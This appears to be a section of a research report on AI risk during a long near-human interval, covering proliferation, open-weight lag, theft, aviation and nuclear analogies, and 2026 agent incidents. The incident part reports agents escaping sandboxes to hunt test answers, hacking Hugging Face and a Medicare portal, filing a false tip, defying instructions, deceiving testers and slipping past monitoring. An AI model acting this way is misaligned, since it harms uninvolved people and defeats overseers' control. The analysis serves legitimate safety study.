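Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. OpenAI released at least four other models in between, and one of them, GPT-5.1, scored slightly below GPT-5. Between early February and mid-May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta released at least seven models that scored between 155 and 157.

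This is good evidence that developers keep producing new models at a similar level of ability. If capabilities had risen half as fast on the same release schedule, OpenAI would have released about twice as many models between 150 and 158. But the added risk might be less than twice as large, because a minor update often has much in common with the model it replaces. The releases that add most to the count may therefore be the most likely to share their predecessors' faults and strengths.

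### The least careful developer

Adding developers affects risk beyond adding models, because developers differ in how careful they are. Suppose four careful developers each run a 0.5% risk of catastrophe in a year and a fifth runs a 5% risk. Their combined yearly risk is 6.9%. Halving the risk from all four careful developers lowers the total only to 5.9%, while halving the risk from the careless one lowers it to 4.4%. A world with many developers can therefore remain dangerous even when most of them have good methods and use them.

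Carelessness isn't the only problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that adding decision-makers can lead to worse decisions even if every one of them is well-meaning and unbiased. In their model, N people can each take some action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The action has a true value V* for the world, which is negative in the bad case. Each person estimates that value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that one person wrongly acts is

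p = 1 − F(−V*),

and the probability that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

This calculation has the same form as the one for repeated independent risks. If the action's true value, V*, is −1 and the errors in people's estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone has a 16% chance of making the mistake. With four people, the chance that someone makes the mistake is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The person who acts is the one with the highest estimate, which tends to be too high.

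Bostrom and his co-authors use the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy was harmful, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and his co-authors leave open whether this was a mistake, but it took only one magazine to reveal the secret. Similarly, nine developers might judge an open-weight model too dangerous to publish, and a tenth might publish it anyway.

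In theory, each person can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence before acting. In an example where the action's value and the errors in people's estimates of it are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. Most AI developers are unlikely to apply such a rule if their rivals ignore it.

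The model also assumes that the errors are independent. Developers who read the same safety research and run the same tests will often make the same mistake, in which case a fifth or tenth developer adds less risk than the formula implies. On the other hand, the people in the model care only about the common good. A company that stands to earn billions from a release has a reason to persuade itself that the release is safe.

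Refusals can cause the same problem as actions. If an agreement needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic participant can block it even when it would benefit all of them. A long pause in AI development would need such an agreement, and each new developer is another that might refuse.

### Followers and leaders

When a leading developer slows down, others catch up with it unless they slow down too. Epoch AI's scores show roughly how quickly. OpenAI reached a score of 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, followed by Google in November and Anthropic in February 2026. Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reached it in April. Z.ai, another Chinese company, missed it by less than a tenth of a point. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the exact order and dates are uncertain, but the level clearly spread from one company to several in less than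 a year.

If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-5 for those nine months, it might not have had five companies alongside it at the end, because followers learn from leaders. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe that Chinese developers have made much of their progress through distillation, although several of the leading ones deny it. If the leader stops improving, developers who depend on distillation have no stronger model to copy, so they might reach the leader's level and then advance much more slowly.

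While one developer pauses, several others could reach the same dangerous level of capability, each with its own methods and standards. Clymer and colleagues argue for slowing the spread of capabilities because coordination becomes harder as more developers reach the frontier. They also acknowledge that proliferation has benefits, such as stronger defences against misuse and less concentration of power.

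### How far open-weight models lag

A new developer needs money, chips and skilled engineers, but anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models is therefore a useful measure of how fast a capability spreads.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and identified the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these calculations. This test is generous to open models, and the average lag rose to six months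 when the open model had to have the higher score outright.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures a narrower ability, hacking, which a misaligned system could use to steal money or escape its developer's control. The UK institute gave the models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks had 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

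*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure. It compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a benchmark index. The best open model in December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released. A month later it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows each day until a better open model is released.

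| Source | Ability measured | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking | Models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months, or 6 for the best US model |

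These measurements differ on whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking, while Epoch AI found that it had widened slightly for general ability. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might grow to nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries and American developers had improved their defences against distillation. The estimates range from about two to ten months, and most fall between three and seven.

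The real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for the public benchmarks. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders can't include them in comparisons. But other errors overstate the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, objects that standard comparisons use simple set-ups and leave out the coding tools that developers train their models with.

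All the measurements are also of past progress. They give the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, but not the time an open model will need to match today's leader. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule.

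### The lag and the length of the interval

If open-weight systems reach near-human level six months after the interval begins, they exist for six months of a one-year interval and nine and a half years of a ten-year one. Making the interval ten times as long therefore makes the period with open systems nineteen times as long. At an illustrative hazard rate of 1% a year, these systems add a risk of 0.5% in the one-year interval and about 9% in the ten-year one.

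This assumes that the lag stays at six months. If AI progress slowed equally everywhere, followers would take longer to catch up. At a tenth of the speed, a six-month lag would become five years, so open near-human systems would exist for half of a ten-year interval, and the added risk would be about 5%. If only the leaders slowed down, the lag would shrink.

Governments could also ban the release of near-human open-weight models, or developers could decide not to release them. There are few signs of either so far. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing hacking risk applies to certain closed models but reportedly not yet to open ones. More companies are also publishing strong open models. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes American releases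 that compete with those of the Chinese developers who led the field for most of 2026.

Open release also removes several ways to reduce the hazard rate. A company that runs its own model can monitor it, block dangerous requests and withdraw it. It loses these controls once other people hold the weights, and they can often reverse the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied. Yet some alignment research, including some of AISI's, requires access to a model's weights. A few months of outside research on an open model might reveal a flaw that its developer had missed, although the flawed copies would remain in circulation.

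### The falling price of a given ability

A model that few people can afford to run adds less exposure than its open weights suggest. Prices have fallen quickly, however. AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that both an open model and an older closed model of similar ability could solve every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Similar open model | Cost per task | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
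| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 months |

The price fell by 60% in one case and by about 98% in the other. Such comparisons exaggerate the fall in real costs if a company sells access cheaply to win customers. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, even though it ran the open models through other providers. Still, the price is what matters to an operator deciding how many copies to run. In October, PYMNTS reported further price cuts by DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax.

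Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an example of what such prices make possible. For about $1,000 each, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks. Such an attack counts as misuse only if a person orders it, but a misaligned AI that earned or stole a little money could buy the same ability.

Developers have also learned to train models with less computation. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about an eighth as much training computation as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from nine months earlier, and scored four points higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, used less than a third as much as the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and scored 22 points higher. These comparisons don't properly measure algorithmic efficiency, because a follower's total leaves out any computation the leaders used to produce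 discoveries or outputs that the follower copied. But the follower's own total is the relevant figure for proliferation.

In August 2025, Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. If this held for near-human AI, a ten-year interval would include nine years in which people could run such systems at home. The finding concerns much weaker models, though, and small models may do better on benchmarks than at long, varied work. In November 2026, a Chinese model that people can run locally scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, another general index, while the best public model scored 65.

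### Theft and escape

Weights can spread without anyone choosing to publish them. A spy, a criminal or a dishonest employee might steal a closed model. Clymer and colleagues point out that thieves could use it to build stronger systems without first assembling a large team of researchers. They also consider an AI that copies its own weights onto the internet, obtains money and computing power, and keeps improving itself. Such a system might take months or years to become extremely dangerous.

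A longer interval gives thieves more attempts. If they had a 10% chance each year of stealing a leading near-human model, they would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten years, and one success is enough because weights are easy to copy. The stolen model would also remain valuable for longer. When progress is fast, a stolen model may be out of date within months, but in a slow interval it could stay close to the frontier for years. Data on open-weight releases don't capture this kind of spread, since thieves have no reason to disclose how far their models lag behind the frontier.

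A longer interval also gives companies more time to secure their model weights. Clymer and colleagues expect that protecting weights against the most capable attackers will take years and require measures far beyond what leading companies do now. A one-year interval might therefore end before good security was in place. If a company spent the first three years of a ten-year interval making its weights very hard to steal, most of the danger of theft would fall within those three years.

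### Computing power and restricted release

Proliferation is limited because the newest models keep requiring larger data centres, even as a given level of ability becomes cheaper. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, more than tripling each year. Epoch AI also found that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. A small developer can therefore stay a few months behind the leaders without ever being able to afford to build the next leading model.

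Unequal access to advanced chips also concentrates power among countries. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 quadrillion when running models. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. If this gap continues, the number of developers able to build superintelligence might stay small through a long interval, even as many more operate near-human systems. Proliferation would then add much more to the hazard rate during the interval than to the danger of the final step to superintelligence.

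The number of copies also depends on chips. Anyone may run a model whose weights are published, but each copy needs hardware that someone must own or rent. A company with a million chips could run far more copies of a misaligned closed model than a scattered public could run of an open one. Counting only operators therefore understates how much the alignment of the leading companies' models matters.

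Those companies have also restricted access to some of their strongest models in 2026. ORF Middle East, a policy institute, observed that the AI systems best able to defend against automated attacks were either unreleased or available only to organisations approved in advance. Restricting access reduces the number of operators and makes distillation harder. The danger inside the companies remains, because a misaligned model there may already have access to valuable computers and research.

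### Whether weaker copies matter

One reply is that an old near-human model run by a careless operator matters less once stronger and better-aligned systems exist. Those systems could find a rogue copy of the old model, repair the damage it does, and outcompete it for money and computing power. If leading companies also own most of the chips, the rogue copy would start with very little computing power. On this view, proliferation increases exposure to weak systems, but their hazard rate falls as the rest of the world becomes more capable.

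The reply is most convincing while the leaders keep improving. If they stop at the near-human level for five years, weaker copies have time to reach the same level, and the leaders lose their advantage. A long interval could therefore be fairly safe from stray copies if the best aligned systems stay a year ahead of everyone else, but much more dangerous if the leaders wait and everyone else catches up.

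The stronger systems must also be better aligned, which is doubtful if they share a hidden flaw with the copies they are supposed to control. They must also be in use where an attack happens. A strong defensive model doesn't help a hospital that isn't among the few customers its developer has approved. And a weaker system can remain dangerous after a stronger one appears. An AI able to design a deadly pathogen keeps that ability, and preventing every attempt may be much harder than making one succeed.

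## Records of failure over time in aviation, nuclear weapons and AI agents

The chance of surviving a long interval depends largely on whether the risk per unit of exposure falls faster than exposure grows. Nobody has decades of data on this for AI, but commercial aviation and nuclear weapons have both carried a risk of disaster for more than half a century. People have learned about those two risks in very different ways.

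### Fifty years of airline safety

Arnold Barnett, a management professor at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra, a former graduate student there, measure the danger of flying by the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die on the journey. They count both accidents and deliberate attacks. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the worldwide results from their 2024 paper:

| Period | Boardings per death |
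|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk per boarding was 39 times lower in the last period than in the first, an average fall of about 7% a year.

Many more people were flying by then. Airlines carried roughly 4 billion passengers a year just before the pandemic, according to MIT News. Death counts give a rough estimate of earlier traffic. Cirium, an aviation data company, says about 1,000 passengers typically died each year before 2000. At one death per 350,000 boardings, that implies about 350 million boardings a year around the early 1970s. Traffic therefore grew about elevenfold while the risk per boarding fell 39-fold. Cirium and Barnett may not count quite the same events, but even if these estimates are off by a fair amount, risk fell by a larger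 factor than traffic grew.

Total passenger deaths also fell, from an average of 680 a year in the 2000s to 304 in the 2010s and about 137 in the five years to 2024, according to Cirium. The last drop was partly due to the pandemic, when far fewer people flew. A single crash can also distort a year's total. Of the 238 passengers who died in 2024, 175 were on one Jeju Air flight.

In the notation of the earlier model, aviation's risk per unit of exposure fell at a rate s of about 0.08 a year, while exposure grew at a rate g of about 0.05. Defenders of a long interval hope for the same pattern with AI. But aviation's exposure grew slowly enough that a 7% annual fall in risk per unit more than offset it. If exposure to near-human AI grew by 65% a year, as in the earlier illustration, the risk per unit would have to fall by 39% a year just to keep the hazard rate level.

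Barnett attributes the improvement to extensive training, the work of safety agencies, and technology such as collision-avoidance systems. All three benefited from experience. Crashes were common enough to reveal many different faults, and no crash prevented the rest of the world from investigating it and changing other aircraft.

Airline safety still varies greatly between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–2022, passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as passengers in the best, even though the risk in the worst group had roughly halved. The least careful operators can therefore improve as fast as everyone else and still be much more dangerous, which matters if near-human AI spreads to many developers.

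The long-term trend also leaves out a danger that appeared suddenly, the spread of Covid-19 on aircraft. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate separately that this spread caused about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. At Cirium's average rate, crashes killed fewer than 400 passengers in that time. Collision alarms and better pilots could not prevent the Covid-19 deaths. An AI developer might similarly spend years reducing familiar failures and then face an unfamiliar one in the next model generation.

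### Nuclear false alarms

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. So a dangerous technology can spread much more slowly than informed people expect. But a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can produce and which inspectors can look for. Copying the weights of an AI model is much easier, so the small number of nuclear powers is weak evidence that near-human AI would stay limited to a few actors.

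Nuclear weapons have remained dangerous for decades, even with few operators. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the chance that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch missiles in response.

In the American warning system, staff hold a conference when one type of sensor indicates a missile. If a second type of sensor agrees, they hold a more serious one. If the threat is convincing, they hold a third, in which the president must decide whether to launch. Between 1977 and 1983, false alarms led to 999 conferences of the first kind and six of the second. No American alarm is known to have reached the third. In 1995, a Norwegian scientific rocket brought Russian leaders to roughly that point, and they decided not to launch. People have mistaken weather, wild animals and the effects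 of a faulty computer chip for signs of an attack.

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to war. If alarms of type i occur at a yearly rate xᵢ, and pᵢⱼ is the chance of each further failure that would have to follow, the yearly rate of inadvertent war is

x = Σᵢ xᵢ ∏ⱼ pᵢⱼ,

and the chance of at least one such war in a year is 1 − e^(−x). For example, if there were one serious false alarm a year, 5% of such alarms reached the president and 10% of those led to a launch, the yearly risk would be about 0.5%.

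Nobody knows most of the real probabilities, so Barrett and colleagues gave each a range. They put the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis between zero and 6%, with 2% most likely, because the Cuban Missile Crisis was the one clear case in 50 years. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from these ranges. The median risk was 0.9% per year and the mean was 2%, while 90% of results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

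Over 37 years, the low end of the main range gives a cumulative risk of inadvertent war below 1%, and the high end gives 93%. The absence of such a war in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 does little to narrow that range. Barrett and colleagues calculate that it rules out only a yearly risk above 8%, at 95% confidence. The years since lower that limit to about 6%, if the risk has stayed constant.

The inputs are also doubtful. The false-alarm counts come from a short period more than 40 years ago, and the American military has not released such figures since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues think that some of their inputs are too high, but that their model omits many ways a war could start. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and general trends than to any single figure.

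The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. A state risk can therefore fall substantially while the dangerous technology still exists. The same could be true of near-human AI if developers gave it fewer permissions or made it easier to stop.

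The aviation industry learned from frequent accidents, none of which threatened civilisation. Nuclear planners have had to learn mostly from false alarms, which reveal faults in the equipment but not how close anyone came to launching. Even a perfect list of alarms would not show how often a serious one ends in war, which is what planners most need to know. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have so far been like aircraft in that they fail often and do limited harm, but a catastrophe caused by a much more capable agent might leave no chance to try again.

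### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious AI incident of 2026 began when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including an unreleased research model, could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, it ran them in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no internet connection, and disabled certain safeguards so the results would reflect the models' true ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. They seem to have been looking for the answers to the test.

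Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions over five days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared forum and nearly 700 of them took part in the attack. No court has yet tested the state's claims.

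The agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed some private data and internal credentials, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Hugging Face said that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. California says the company's security team spent two weeks on repairs. The incident harmed a company that had no part in the test, but the harm was much smaller than one might expect from the number of agents.

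Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and acknowledged its role two days later. It had missed earlier signs. According to its report, agents communicated with each other in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. California also alleges that OpenAI interpreted a monitoring tool's alert on 27 June as part of the test, and that testing resumed three days after the outage. Developers can learn from small failures how to prevent a larger one, but only if they recognise them as failures.

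OpenAI said the agents' actions were unintended and came from their attempts to solve the tests. The attack was still misalignment, because the agents pursued a goal by means that nobody had authorised, even though it didn't require a hidden plan to seize power. It also showed how a flaw in one or two models can produce hundreds of failures at once. OpenAI responded with more isolated sandboxes, less internet access, tighter control over model weights and more monitoring.

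### Other incidents in 2026

Before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without anyone noticing. On 19 June, Australian time, it was researching medical spending when it got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of "billions" of agent runs, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. The agency did not see the email until the next day. The incident led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

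Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all from hacking tests in which it had mistakenly given models access to the internet. One model read a user's personal information after trying and failing to abort. Another mistook a real business for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. A third broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and a fourth published a malicious software package that real systems installed. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that the package had run on 15 systems and that the misconfigured tests went back to April. Some of the failures had therefore probably gone undetected for months.

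On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents in which its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form against instructions, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). These incidents involved little hacking skill. An agent that can only send messages and fill in forms can still waste police time or accuse an innocent person.

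In August, the UK's AISI published test results showing that AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI and acted online, Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. One tried to trick a person into running malicious code, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. Hindustan Times reports 19 actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

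In October, about 40 agents probed Epoch AI's website during an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. Trajectory said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not independently confirm this. The researchers had asked the agents for answers to maths problems that did not exist and had told them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that within three hours the agents sent over 36,000 requests to a test address that Epoch AI had prepared and tried more than 200 times to reach its evaluation logs. Epoch AI noticed the activity on its own. When the researchers switched to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the real one. The case became public in mid-November.

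Failures also occurred outside formal tests. Meta's agent, Muse, read an employee's private messages in the Signal app, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. More than 24 internal posts at Meta described actions nobody had requested. Meta called the Signal access and the unrequested actions "isolated incidents" and blamed several of the actions on hallucinations. In late November, Signal blocked screenshots of its app to make such access harder. The security company NewCore reported that two of xAI's agents had tried and failed 31 times in five days to open apps on its staff accounts. One owner had told an agent four times not to act on its own.

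### Pauses and repeated failures

OpenAI paused training twice after these incidents. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August, along with a shift of resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to training for models close to release and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August.

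Just over three weeks later, on 20 September, another agent escaped during a training run. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

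OpenAI had become much faster at noticing such failures:

| Incident | Time until OpenAI noticed | Time until OpenAI disclosed it or told the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Up to 54 days | 83 days |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 8 days | 10 days |
| Escape during training, 20 September | About 15 minutes | 5 days |

Three cases can't establish a trend, though they look like rapid learning. The September agent was in a training run that OpenAI was monitoring after two months of security work, while the Medicare incident surfaced only in a later review. OpenAI also found other agents that had reached outside services by a similar route, and its monitoring had not rated every case as severely as the company expected. Because one agent hadn't found the information it was looking for, some reviewers had assumed it had failed to get out. One prompt alert also did not lead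 to the agent being stopped quickly.

OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September, after also disclosing that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), and said it expected to need further pauses. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the escape, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, while California counts five days from the announcement.

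The eleven-day pause was long enough for OpenAI to make some useful repairs. It had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments, and they found ways out that its engineers hadn't known about, which OpenAI then closed. It also added two independent barriers against the September escape route, either of which should be enough to block it, and decided not to return the model involved to training.

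It is harder to judge whether the repairs were sufficient. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models and internal systems.

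Anthropic's pause was more limited. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says the company halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The disclosures of 9 October alone don't show whether its agents misbehaved again after that, because an incident can become known long after it happens.

OpenAI disclosed another problem on 18 November. A few weeks earlier, an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing emails secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in the material an AI reads. If so, an attempt to make models safer had produced a new fault. Aircraft engineers can also introduce faults when they make repairs, but they can usually inspect the part they changed.

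These pauses applied to training, testing and internal use. Customers could still use models the companies had already released, so the pauses delayed stronger systems but did not end exposure to existing ones. The pauses were also too short to show what would happen during a pause lasting several years.

### Why the incidents give no hazard rate

These incidents are hard to count, which makes it hard to estimate a yearly chance of catastrophe from them. The total depends on whether one counts escapes, victims or any unexpected behaviour. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 cases public when the state sued. Not all of these were successful attacks. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relays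 a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

Calculating a rate also requires a denominator. Barnett divides deaths by boardings, but nobody publishes the number of tasks that AI agents perform worldwide. AISI's results give a rate of 8%. If developers found 20,000 comparable episodes in 2 billion runs (invented figures, but consistent with the "tens of thousands" and "billions" in the reports), the rate would be 0.001%. Even an accurate count of runs would be a poor measure of exposure, because a run could be anything from a short question to several days of work.

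The number of incidents can rise while the risk per agent falls, if the use of agents grows faster. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. If the use of agents grew by half over the same months, reported incidents per agent fell by more than a quarter. The August figure also followed weeks of publicity about Hugging Face, which may have led people to report cases they would previously have ignored.

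Many of the incidents happened in tests that differed from normal use. OpenAI had disabled safeguards before the Hugging Face attack, and says that the protections in its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task and told them to persist. Such tests may exaggerate how often agents misbehave for customers. But researchers examine test runs closely, while a customer may never learn that an agent opened the wrong file. Cross reports a survey by the security company Salt Security in which nearly half of security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. However, "suspected" is a broad category, and Salt Security sells protection against such problems.

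AI models also change quickly, and a developer may replace one within months. Barrett and colleagues could use false-alarm data from the 1970s and 1980s because they assumed that the warning systems had kept the same basic structure. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the Hugging Face attack, so its failure rate may be a poor guide to how OpenAI's public models behave. Unlike these incidents, simulated tests let researchers compare one model generation with the next under the same conditions.

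Disclosure also depends on how thoroughly each company looks for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its old runs, and a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. A long list of incidents may therefore reflect dangerous models or a thorough search. People can also blame AI for failures it did not cause. In November, some speculated that a superintelligence was behind outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, but investigators pointed to ordinary technical faults, according to IBTimes UK.

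Perfect counts would still leave the most important number unknown, which is the share of incidents that would grow into a catastrophe. At 11.3 incidents a day, there would be about 4,100 in a year. The implied risk depends almost entirely on the share one assumes:

| Share of incidents that become catastrophes | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4% |
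| 1 in 10,000 | 34% |

A year without a catastrophe is unsurprising in any of these cases. The calculation also assumes that minor and catastrophic failures have the same causes. If a catastrophe required an AI to plan patiently and conceal its aims, stopping thousands of clumsy break-ins might do little to prevent it.

The share could also rise as models become more capable. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a stronger group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, a repeat of the July attack could be far more destructive in 2027, even if agents escape no more often than they do now.

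## Gradual disempowerment during a long interval

People could lose control of the future even if every AI system does what its operator asks, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which did something their developer never wanted. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that steady improvements in AI could eventually leave people without real influence, even if capabilities never jump and AI systems never conspire to seize power. The loss could be permanent even if nobody died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats permanent disempowerment separately from extinction.

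### Why institutions serve people

Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Ideas also depend on people to spread them, so a culture that left its members unable to work or raise children would usually lose ground to others. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit writes that civilisation serves human interests, to the extent that it does, mostly because people are useful in these ways.

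Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including art, companionship and decision-making, which could remove the need for human participation. This could happen without anyone planning it. A manager may replace a department with AI because it costs less, and a minister may let an AI draft a law because it works faster.

Competition then puts those who automate more slowly at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies each spend $10,000 a month on work. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for $1,000 each, while the other uses ten AI workers. If an AI worker produces as much as a person, the fully automated company produces two-thirds more for the same money. It can cut its prices until its rival automates too or goes bankrupt. An army that waits for a person to approve every decision could be at a similar disadvantage.

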